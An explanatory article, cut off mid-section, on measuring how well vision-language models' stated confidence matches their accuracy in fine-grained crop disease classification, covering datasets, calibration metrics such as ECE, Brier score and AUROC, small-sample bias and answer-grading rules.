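# Confidence calibration of vision-language models on fine-grained image classification

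## The task, the models and what a matching confidence means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can name what a photograph shows and, if prompted, state how confident it is. In *SAGE* (2026), a dataset and test of crop disease diagnosis, researchers at Iowa State University and New York University gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet a photograph of a soybean leaf with small round spots, grey in the centre and reddish-brown at the edge, and a list of 25 candidate diseases. The model correctly answered "frogeye leaf spot" with a confidence of 0.93.

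That 0.93 is a stated confidence, the number or word a model writes when asked how sure it is. Papers also call it verbalized or self-reported confidence. The prompt asked for a value between 0.0 and 1.0 but did not explain whether 0.93 should mean 93 right answers in 100 or merely "quite sure". Only a comparison with many known answers can show which meaning fits.

The model also received eight reference examples and written descriptions of each disease's symptoms. Reference examples are labelled images, or descriptions of them, that a model receives alongside the image it has to classify. Without reference examples or task-specific training, the classification would have been zero-shot, though the model may still have seen the disease in its earlier training. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found that VLMs did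 better on classes that appeared more often in their training data.

### From photograph to text

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). The encoder turns the image into a series of embeddings, lists of numbers that each describe a patch of the picture. The projector converts each embedding into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the question as one sequence. The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a projector of only 50 million.

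The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each token has a probability that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | image, question) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

The model generates a stated confidence such as "0.93" as text, just as it generates the name "frogeye". The token probability is a separate quantity that the model assigns internally to the words of its answer, and users can see it only if the developer exposes it. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two small models, the token probability at its best separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while the stated confidence did no better than chance.

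A trained classifier gives its confidence as numerical scores, so it doesn't need to put it into words. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained a neural network to sort leaf photographs into 38 classes. The last layer of such a network produces one score per class, and a normalising step makes the scores add up to 1. CLIP-style models also score every class, but they do it by comparing the image with captions. They turn the image and a caption such as "a photo of a [class name]" into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They repeat this for each class and predict the one whose caption is most similar to the image.

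A VLM writes free text, which may not match any class on the list. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the true class name appeared anywhere in the text. They also tried computing the probability of every class name and picking the highest. This gives a VLM a score for every class, as a classifier has, but it requires a separate calculation for each class. Class names also differ in length, so one has to choose between adding up the token scores and averaging them. On photographs of car models, one small VLM of the time got 48.8% right with the sum and 1.2% with the average.

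The soybean answer includes a confidence for only one disease. A grower can't tell from it how the remaining 0.07 is divided among the other 24 candidates, and has to ask again to find out which is second most likely.

### Classes that look alike

Fine-grained classification means assigning an image to one of several classes that differ only in small visual details. The task is also difficult because members of the same class can differ a good deal, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*. For example, two diseases of one crop can differ only in the outline, colour or texture of a few spots on the leaf, while the same disease looks different when mild and when severe, or in sun and in shade.

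Frogeye leaf spot, a soybean disease, has several lookalikes. The Crop Protection Network's *Frogeye Leaf Spot*, a 2016 guide for growers by university extension specialists, includes Phyllosticta leaf spot among them. Phyllosticta lesions can have tiny dark specks in the middle, where frogeye lesions may have grey fuzz. In *PlantDoc*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) concede that bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot on tomato look so similar that they are hard to label by eye. In *LeafNet*, Nguyen Quoc, Dao and Quach (2026) give the example of brown spot and rice blast, two rice diseases that both begin as brown-black dead patches.

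Sometimes a photo lacks the information needed to classify it. Certain herbicides cause round spots on soybean leaves with the same reddish-brown margin as frogeye leaf spot. The Crop Protection Network tells growers to distinguish the two by where the spots occur. Herbicide injury appears on the older, lower leaves and across the whole field at once, while frogeye starts higher on the plant and in small pockets of the field. A close-up of one leaf shows none of this, so a model given only the close-up should state a moderate confidence, however well it recognizes visual details.

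### The image collections

PlantVillage is the standard collection of leaf photographs, with 54,306 images in 38 classes (later counts differ by a few images). Each class pairs one of 14 crops with a disease or with "healthy". *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) describes how the photographers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and shot them outdoors with a single camera. They often took several pictures of the same leaf. Li and colleagues note that not all of the 38 classes are fine-grained, since an orange leaf is easy to tell from a tomato leaf. The hard comparisons are between classes of the same crop.

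The uniform backgrounds contain clues to the class, evidently because the photographing conditions differed from class to class. Noyan trained a simple model on only eight pixels from the border of each image, which contain no information about disease. It named the right class 49.0% of the time, against 2.6% for guessing. A model trained on such images can therefore be confident and correct because of cues that are absent from photographs taken in a field. Mohanty and colleagues' classifier was 99.35% accurate on held-out PlantVillage images but only 31.4% accurate on 121 images from other sources.

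PlantDoc, the usual contrast, holds 2,598 images of 13 crops in 27 classes, 17 of them diseases, with natural backgrounds and uneven light. People often call these field photographs, which is roughly true, but Singh and colleagues selected them from about 20,900 pictures they downloaded from Google Images and Ecosia. Four people sorted the downloads using published guidelines, with two checking each image. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked deep expertise in plant disease and that some labels may be wrong. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) also reports laboratory shots and watermarked images in the collection. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) had to remove pictures that appeared in more than one class before using the dataset.

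If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right and always states a confidence of 1.0 will appear overconfident by five percentage points. PlantDoc shares 21 classes with PlantVillage, so researchers can keep the diseases fixed and change only the kind of photograph.

*Food-101* (Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool, 2014) poses the same problem with food, using 1,000 photographs of each of 101 dishes. A person reviewed the 250 test images of each dish. Bossard and colleagues deliberately left the 750 training images of each dish uncleaned, including some wrong labels, so anyone who draws reference examples from them will sometimes give the model a mislabelled image.

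### What it means for confidence to match

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, put it by example: when a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers, about 90% of them should be right. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that the model uses. The left side is the share of right answers among all those to which the model attached the number p. The soybean answer was right, but this tells us next to nothing about whether 0.93 was the right number, and a wrong answer would not have told us much more. One has to collect many answers given at about 0.93 and count.

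Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy takes a lot of images. The soybean test in *SAGE* used 74. If these were spread evenly over ten confidence levels, each level would have about seven answers, and one more mistake would change the accuracy at that level by about 14 percentage points.

Confidence can "track correctness" in two ways. It can match the model's accuracy, which is calibration, or it can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is ordering. A model can do well on either and fail on the other. Suppose a model identifies 60 of 100 leaves correctly and states 0.60 every time. It is perfectly calibrated on those images, but its confidence is useless for finding the 40 mistakes. Now suppose it states 0.95 on the 60 right answers and 0.90 on the 40 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.93 against an accuracy of 60%, but a threshold between 0.90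 and 0.95 identifies every mistake. Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ordering. With enough labelled images, one can learn that 0.90 means wrong and adjust the scores, but no adjustment to a constant 0.60 can separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure calibration with expected calibration error and ordering with AUROC, while the Brier score responds to both.

### What hangs on the number

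How a soybean grower should treat a disease depends on which disease it is. Fungicide can control frogeye leaf spot. However, it does nothing against bacterial blight, according to a plant pathologist in Purdue University's *Soybean producers should ID foliar diseases, consider management options* (2013). Bacterial blight is easily confused with brown spot, a fungal disease. For the 2017 season, Ohio State University advised spraying soybeans at the pod stage only for frogeye, and only on susceptible varieties where the disease was easy to find.

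The University of Illinois Plant Clinic (2013) describes a mistake of this kind. A farmer wanted to know why his fungicide was not working. The disease in the middle of the canopy turned out to be bacterial pustule. The lower leaves looked like a clear case of Septoria brown spot, but under the microscope they showed bacterial ooze and no fungal spores.

The Crop Protection Network advises growers to send suspect plants to a laboratory before they act. But severe frogeye around flowering can reduce yield by up to 35%, and fungicide works best during pod development, so a slow diagnosis may come too late to help. A trustworthy confidence score would help a grower decide whether to spray now, wait or call an adviser.

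How accurate the stated confidence has to be depends on the costs. If a spray costs a quarter of what it saves when the disease is frogeye, and saves nothing otherwise, spraying pays on average whenever the chance of frogeye exceeds 0.25. If the model states 0.93 and the true figure is 0.60, the grower sprays either way and the error is harmless. If the spray costs three quarters of what it saves, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the same error leads the grower to spray at an expected loss. The grower therefore needs confidence values that are close to the true probabilities. An adviser with time to check only 20 photographs out of 100 needs only a correct ranking to pick the 20 most doubtful.

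### Calibrated on what?

Whether the formula above holds depends on the images and the prompt as well as the model. Suppose a model labels round spots with a purple rim as frogeye, always with a confidence of 0.90. In a district where nine in ten such spots are frogeye, it is calibrated. In a district where Phyllosticta leaf spot is just as common, the same model is right half the time, so its confidence is 40 points too high.

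Measurements show shifts of this size in practice. Xuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, on several sets of questions about images. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was about 5 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions from many disciplines, and 24 points on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures. When they gave GPT-4.1 the same mathematical content as a picture and as text, the gap was 11 points for the picture and under 1 point for the text. None of these questions involves look-alike classes, so the figures do not carry over to identifying leaves, though there is little reason to expect better calibration there.

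The traces in *SAGE* include an example of the same thing on a plant. The photograph shows bleached soybean stems dotted with black specks, caused by a fungal disease called anthracnose. Claude Sonnet, given four reference examples and no symptom descriptions, answered Phomopsis with a confidence of 0.62. With the descriptions added, it answered charcoal rot at 0.88. The larger Claude Opus, given the descriptions and eight reference examples, also answered charcoal rot, at 0.92. All three answers were wrong, and the confidence was highest in the run with the most help. But this is only one photograph, and the last run changed both the model and the number of examples, so it isn't clear which change raised the confidence.

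## Measures that score stated confidence

Scoring a model's confidence requires knowing its stated confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model classifies the disease in 100 leaf photographs and gets 60 right. Its stated confidence is 0.95 for half of the photographs and 0.80 for the other half.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
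| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

The more confident answers are right more often, as they should be, but the two stated confidence levels are far too high, and no single measure captures both facts.

### Confidence against accuracy

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is the mean confidence minus the accuracy. The mean confidence here is 0.875 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 0.275.

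A badly calibrated model can still have a gap of zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model had stated 0.50 on the first 50 leaves and 0.70 on the other 50. Its mean confidence would equal its accuracy, 0.60, even though its stated confidence would be 20 points too low on one half and 20 points too high on the other.

A reliability diagram shows such errors by plotting accuracy against confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The leaf example has two points, (0.95, 0.70) and (0.80, 0.50), both well below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the diagonal may be based on only three answers, so the counts should appear beside the diagram.

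Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of all answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. For the leaves,

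ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.275

This equals the overconfidence gap because the errors in both bins are in the same direction. With stated values of 0.50 and 0.70, the gap would be zero but the ECE would be 0.20. The ECE has no sign, so it can't distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest distance in any bin, which is 0.30 for the leaves. They intend it for high-risk uses, but in a small test, chance variation in one bin can determine it.

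### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. A right answer at 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.80 the amounts are 0.04 and 0.64. Over the 100 leaves this comes to 30.6, so the Brier score is 0.306. (Work on trained classifiers sometimes uses an older version that sums over all classes and runs from 0 to 2. The two versions are not comparable.)

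The score splits into three parts, and the split explains most of what is confusing about it. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it in the form

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With acc for the overall accuracy, the parts are:

- reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − acc)²
- uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

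Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. For the leaves it is 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.076. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The accuracies of 0.70 and 0.50 are each only 0.10 from the overall accuracy of 0.60, so resolution is just 0.01. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.076 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.306. This sum is exact if each stated confidence value has its own bin, but Siegert notes that with wider bins the parts may not add up to the score.

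In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. One group practised with a classifier that displayed cautious probabilities. Afterwards, without the classifier, that group's reliability term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041, clearly more than in the groups that saw other displays. Its resolution rose by only 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the other groups. Splitting the Brier score into these two terms shows that the group had mainly learned to be less sure, with little sign of a special gain in telling the cells apart, a distinction the Brier score alone could not have shown.

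Uncertainty also serves as a benchmark because it is the Brier score of a forecaster who states the overall accuracy every time. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls it "the score to beat", and the leaf model does not beat it.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Each right answer adds a loss of −ln(c) and each wrong one −ln(1 − c), so the loss for a wrong answer is 1.6 at a confidence of 0.80 and 3.0 at 0.95. The average over the leaves is 0.925. A wrong answer at a confidence of 1.0 has infinite loss, and models do state 1.0, so researchers have to cap the confidence below that. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's MedGemma on microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. For the same answers, the log loss of its stated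 confidence was 2.09 with a cap just below 1.0 and 1.83 with a cap of 0.99. Because the result depends on the cap, the Brier score is the safer choice for stated confidence.

### Sorting right answers from wrong

AUROC concerns only the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

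The 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 × 25 = 875 of them, and the two are equal in 35 × 15 + 25 × 25 = 1,150. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (875 + 575) / 2,400 = 0.604, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Halving every stated confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The risk-coverage curve more closely reflects how a user acts on stated confidence, accepting answers above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accepting all the leaf answers gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 40%. Accepting only those at 0.95 gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 30%. No threshold gets the risk below 30%.

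Some researchers plot the accuracy of the accepted answers instead of the risk, and average it over all coverages. For the leaves, that average is about 0.67. Accepting answers in random order would give 0.60, and accepting all the correct answers before any wrong ones would give 0.91.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) found in *Adapt or Calibrate?* that a good AUROC or a low ECE does not guarantee a useful curve on medical image questions. They looked for thresholds that would reliably keep the error among accepted answers at or below 20%. On one set of questions, a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.627 let them accept 2.1% of the answers, while one with an AUROC of 0.625 let them accept 7.1%. The result depended on how cleanly a score separated its most confident answers from the rest, which both AUROC and ECE obscure by averaging over all answers.

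### The model that always states 0.60

The table compares two models that each get 60 of 100 leaves right. The original model states a confidence of 0.95 or 0.80, and the other always states 0.60. The last column shows the original model with each stated confidence replaced by the model's accuracy at that level, so 0.95 becomes 0.70 and 0.80 becomes 0.50.

| Measure | States 0.95 and 0.80 | Always states 0.60 | Corrected to 0.70 and 0.50 |
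|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Log loss | 0.925 | 0.673 | 0.652 |
| AUROC | 0.604 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The constant model beats the original on ECE, Brier score and log loss. Its ECE is zero because the single confidence value it reports happens to equal its accuracy. The resolution and reliability terms of its Brier score are both zero. The original model's Brier score improves by 0.01 because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly, but worsens by 0.076 because it is overconfident.

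The constant model is still useless for deciding which answers to check. An adviser with time to check 50 photographs would have to pick them at random and, on average, find 20 of the 40 mistakes. With the original model, the adviser would check the answers at 0.80 and find 25. If the same pattern holds on new leaves, correcting the original model's confidence values would also give it a better Brier score than the constant model.

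Real models can come close to stating the same confidence for every image. MedGemma did so on 96% of the tissue images. When Sinhal and colleagues fitted a correction to its stated confidence, the ECE on held-out images fell from 0.553 to 0.010. But the Brier score was then 0.240, exactly the score obtained by assigning the average accuracy to every image, so someone who saw only the ECE would wrongly think the correction had solved the problem.

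### Round numbers, bins and ties

A trained classifier's scores can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so researchers sort them into bins. Stated confidence usually falls on far fewer values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on text questions. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

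Most bins are then empty, and the ECE depends heavily on where the few occupied values fall. When Dai and Wang scored one set of GPT-5.2's answers, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty bins of equal width, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. The choice of bins can therefore change the reported error by a factor of two, yet many papers mention it only in passing. Xuan and colleagues used ten bins and Sinhal and colleagues used fifteen, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable.

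Round values cause a further problem because they tend to fall exactly on the edge of a bin. For example, the leaf model's stated confidences of 0.50 and 0.70 can be sorted into four bins of equal width. If each bin includes its upper edge, as in Guo and colleagues' definition, the two values fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.20. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, both values fall into the bin from 0.50 to 0.75, the errors cancel, and the ECE is zero.

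Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid empty bins, but when half the answers state the same confidence, the software has to split them between bins by their order in the file. Giving each stated value its own bin and merging only the rare ones is better. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of values before interpreting any calibration measure.

Ties also affect the measures of order. In the leaf example, almost half of the right-wrong pairs are ties. Counting them as successes would give an AUROC of 0.844, while counting them as failures would give 0.365. With MedGemma, both images had the same confidence in 92% of all pairs. When Sinhal and colleagues shuffled the tied answers 200 times on a subset of 1,800 images, the average accuracy of the accepted answers ranged from 0.328 to 0.386 depending only on the order. They therefore report the expected value over all orders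 and the share of ties.

### What 75 images can establish

ECE is biased upward in small samples when a model is well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will fall a little above or below the diagonal in each bin by chance. Because ECE uses absolute distances, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier on samples of 200 images and found that its ECE was systematically well above zero.

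Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 75 images, about the size of the soybean test in *SAGE*, and states confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 15 images each. Its true calibration error is zero, but its ECE will be about 0.09 on average. With 1,500 images, it would be about 0.02. A model with an ECE of 0.09 on 75 images may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

The bias matters most when comparing well-calibrated models or checking whether a correction has worked. Roelofs and colleagues chose among three correction methods for each of ten classifiers, and using the usual ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. Giving each bin the same number of answers reduces the bias, as does using estimators that subtract the part of the error due to chance. Using more bins does not help, because each bin then has fewer answers.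 In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the bound on the error of a binned estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, even with the best number of bins, so halving the bound takes eight times as many images.

If the leaf example is scaled down to 75 images, with 37 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 26 are right, and 38 at 0.80, of which 19 are right, the accuracy is again 60%. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that behaves well in small samples, runs from 49% to 70%. The overconfidence gap is 0.27, with an interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.38. The AUROC is 0.61, with an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. So 75 images are plenty to show that this model is overconfident, but too few to show that its confidence is informative.

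A bootstrap can give such intervals for the gap, the Brier score and the AUROC. One draws 75 images at random from the original 75, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, does this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. This is not enough for ECE because, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, resampling shows how much an estimate varies but not how far it is biased. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version of the error that squares the distances, but it relies on large-sample theory. With 75 images, it makes more sense to treat the gap and its interval as the main result and to report the ECE next to the value that a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated confidences would get by chance. In the scaled-down example, that value is about 0.04, and the observed ECE is 0.27.

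All of these intervals assume independent images. If the 75 photographs show 25 plants, three each, the true uncertainty is larger, because a model that misclassifies one photograph of a plant will probably misclassify the others. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per plant and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the variance doubles, and the 75 photographs provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Resampling whole plants instead of single photographs accounts for this correlation. Sinhal and colleagues could not resample whole slides because the public version of their tissue images does not record which slide each image came from.

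### One disease at a time

An average over classes can hide a disease that the model always gets wrong. Suppose ten of the 100 leaves have Phyllosticta leaf spot, and the model calls every one of them frogeye at 0.95. The totals stay the same, with a gap of 0.275, but the gap is 0.95 on the ten Phyllosticta leaves and 0.20 on the other 90. Correcting the stated confidences to 0.70 and 0.50 would bring the overall ECE to zero, but the model would still misclassify every Phyllosticta leaf, with a stated confidence of 0.70.

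MedGemma behaved very similarly. It recognised none of the 1,045 validation images of stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. Its mean confidence stayed close to 0.95 whatever class it named, but it was right 23% of the time when it answered "smooth muscle" and up to 68% of the time for other common answers.

Class-wise calibration applies the definition of calibration to each class separately. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), each class has its own calibration function, the true frequency of class j among the images to which the model gives class j a probability of p:

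f_j(p) = P(class is j | probability stated for j = p)

The model is calibrated for that class if f_j(p) = p. Each class also has its own reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Calculating these requires a probability for every class on every image, but a VLM normally gives one only for the class it names. Unless the evaluator prompts for the full list, they can only compare confidence with accuracy across the answers that name a given disease.

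That comparison is the relevant one for a grower, who sees the model's answer but not the true disease. It can still miss the problem. If the model answers "frogeye" at 0.95 on 30 leaves, 20 with frogeye and the ten with Phyllosticta, the gap for "frogeye" answers is 0.28, hardly different from the overall figure. Only a table of true diseases against named diseases shows that all ten errors are Phyllosticta leaves labelled "frogeye".

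Grouping by true disease can produce a large gap for one disease even when the model is calibrated. The model that labels every purple-rimmed spot frogeye with 0.90 confidence is calibrated where nine in ten such spots are frogeye, yet it is wrong about every case of Phyllosticta. Such a gap does not prove bad calibration, but it does show which growers will get the wrong advice.

Class-wise figures need many more images. A set of 75 photographs split evenly across 25 diseases has only three of each. If the model gets all three wrong, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for its accuracy on that disease is still 56%. If it gets ten out of ten wrong, the upper limit is 28%.

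### Who decides that an answer is right

Every measure above requires knowing which answers are right. With free text, someone has to choose a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct, and that choice can change the scores even when the model's answers and confidence stay the same.

Suppose that ten of the 40 leaf answers marked wrong gave the Latin name of the right fungus, and that a new rule accepts them. Accuracy rises to 70% and the ECE falls from 0.275 to 0.175. The change in AUROC depends on the confidence of those ten answers. If all ten had a confidence of 0.95, the AUROC rises from 0.604 to 0.738, which makes the confidence look quite informative. If all ten had a confidence of 0.80, the two confidence groups become equally accurate and the AUROC falls to 0.5, which makes the confidence look worthless.

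Exact match, the strictest rule, requires the answer to equal the label. It rejects synonyms, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is. Looser rules, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, search the text for the correct name and can be too lenient. They would mark "frogeye, or possibly Phyllosticta" correct whichever of the two diseases the image showed. A model presumably hedges like this when its confidence is low, so these rules mark answers correct in the cases where confidence should predict mistakes. Extracting the label can also introduce errors. Sinhal and colleagues at first used a program that searched the whole response for class names in a fixed order. When a response answered "background" and then remarked that there was no debris, the program recorded the answer as "debris". Correcting this changed 193 of MedGemma's 10,004 labels.

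Multiple choice removes the doubt about grading, but it changes the task. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and the wrong options may be easy to rule out. A calibration result from multiple choice therefore does not carry over to free naming.

The third common rule is to have a language model judge each answer against the label. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven correctness rules on text questions. Changing only the rule altered both the AUROC values and the ranking of the confidence methods. On 450 answers that people had graded, the language-model judges agreed best with the human grades, and most of the rules that measure overlap in wording or meaning agreed poorly.

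Santilli and colleagues also prove that random grading errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, while errors related to the confidence score distort the result in one direction. In their data, some grading rules marked long answers as wrong too often, and some confidence scores were automatically lower for long answers, so those scores looked better than they were. The same could happen if one model both answered and judged, since it might make the same mistakes in both roles.

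The rule does not always make a large difference. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that exact match, word overlap and the score from a specially trained language model correlated closely on short answers, though a language model prompted to act as judge departed from the trained model's score on some datasets. Disease names are short, so a careful list of synonyms may be enough.

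A judge's verdicts have to be checked in any case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge free-form answers about medical images, then had a person judge a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 96.5% of the sample, and in most of the disagreements the judge had rejected an answer that the person accepted. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that a judge's verdicts are partly random and that most earlier work ignores this. It uses the average over several judges as its reference.

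Studies also need a rule for scoring refusals and answers outside the list of classes. Sinhal and colleagues counted tissue names outside their nine classes as errors. Xuan and colleagues, who used factual questions, computed the ECE only over those the model attempted. Both choices are defensible, but a model that declines the hard images will appear better calibrated under the second.

### What to expect from a sound study

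The most useful thing a study can print is a table that lists each stated confidence value with the number of answers and the number correct, like the table for the 100 leaves. A reader can use it to recalculate the gap, the ECE under any binning, the Brier score, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve.

A study should also report the accuracy and the overconfidence gap, each with a 95% interval that accounts for repeated photographs of the same plant. It should give the number and type of bins with the ECE, and the uncertainty term with the Brier score, which should be the lower of the two. The AUROC needs an interval and the share of tied pairs. For anyone who plans to act on the confidence, the risk at two or three levels of coverage matters more than any of these. A study of look-alike classes should also show which diseases the model confuses, with the number of images of each, and give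 the rule for marking an answer correct. If there is room for only two numbers, they should be the overconfidence gap and the AUROC.

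## How a model produces a confidence and what moves it

The measures above work on any confidence value, wherever it comes from. A VLM's confidence can come from at least five sources, which differ in how much computation they need per photograph and what access to the model they require.

| Source of the confidence | Extra cost per photograph | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A number the model writes after its answer | A few tokens, or one short extra call | Text output |
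| The token probability of the answer | None | Token probabilities |
| The probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | One short extra call | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among repeated samples | One full answer per extra sample | Text output |
| The change in the answer when the image is missing | At least one extra call | Text output, or internal states for a finer comparison |

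### Asking for a number

Researchers can request the answer and the confidence in a single prompt. Xuan and colleagues told the model to reason step by step if that helped, then give its answer and its confidence in marked fields. Their prompt included a sample output with a confidence of 80%, which may bias the model's stated confidence towards that number.

The alternative is to send the answer back in a second prompt and ask how sure the model is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of whether VLMs use the image at all, did this with a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the model and the test, 4% to 11% of the responses contained no number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". The study excluded these responses. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) entered a confidence of 50 whenever the number was missing. If a tenth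 of the numbers are missing and the rest average 90, this rule lowers the mean confidence to 86.

With either prompt, the stated confidence is not calculated from the token probability of the answer, although training can teach the model to make the two agree. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, a benchmark of text models, found that the reliability of stated confidence depended strongly on how the model was asked, and that some prompts produced well-calibrated numbers.

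Stated confidence has the advantage that any model that writes text can supply it. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) used it in *Know What You do Not Know* because the proprietary models they studied did not provide token probabilities. In one of their examples, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, correctly pointed out a tag on an ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the picture, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

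### Reading the token probability

Token probability is easiest to define when the model picks from a lettered list. Dang and colleagues take the log-probability z of each option's label and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the labels for frogeye, Phyllosticta and brown spot have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.05, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.05. The confidence in frogeye is then 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. The model already computes the label probabilities, so reading them requires no extra computation, and they also show which disease is second most likely.

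Free naming is harder because one disease can have several names. If the model gives "frogeye leaf spot" a probability of 0.50 and "Cercospora sojina", the fungus that causes it, 0.40, each name looks doubtful even though the disease has a total probability of 0.90. Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem. Once the model has written that grey centres and reddish-brown margins point to frogeye, the word "frogeye" is almost certain to follow, so its probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different diagnosis.

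### Asking whether the answer is correct

Another approach is to show the model the photograph, the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the token probabilities of the two words. If "true" gets 0.60 and "false" gets 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This should solve the synonym problem, since either name for frogeye would count as true.

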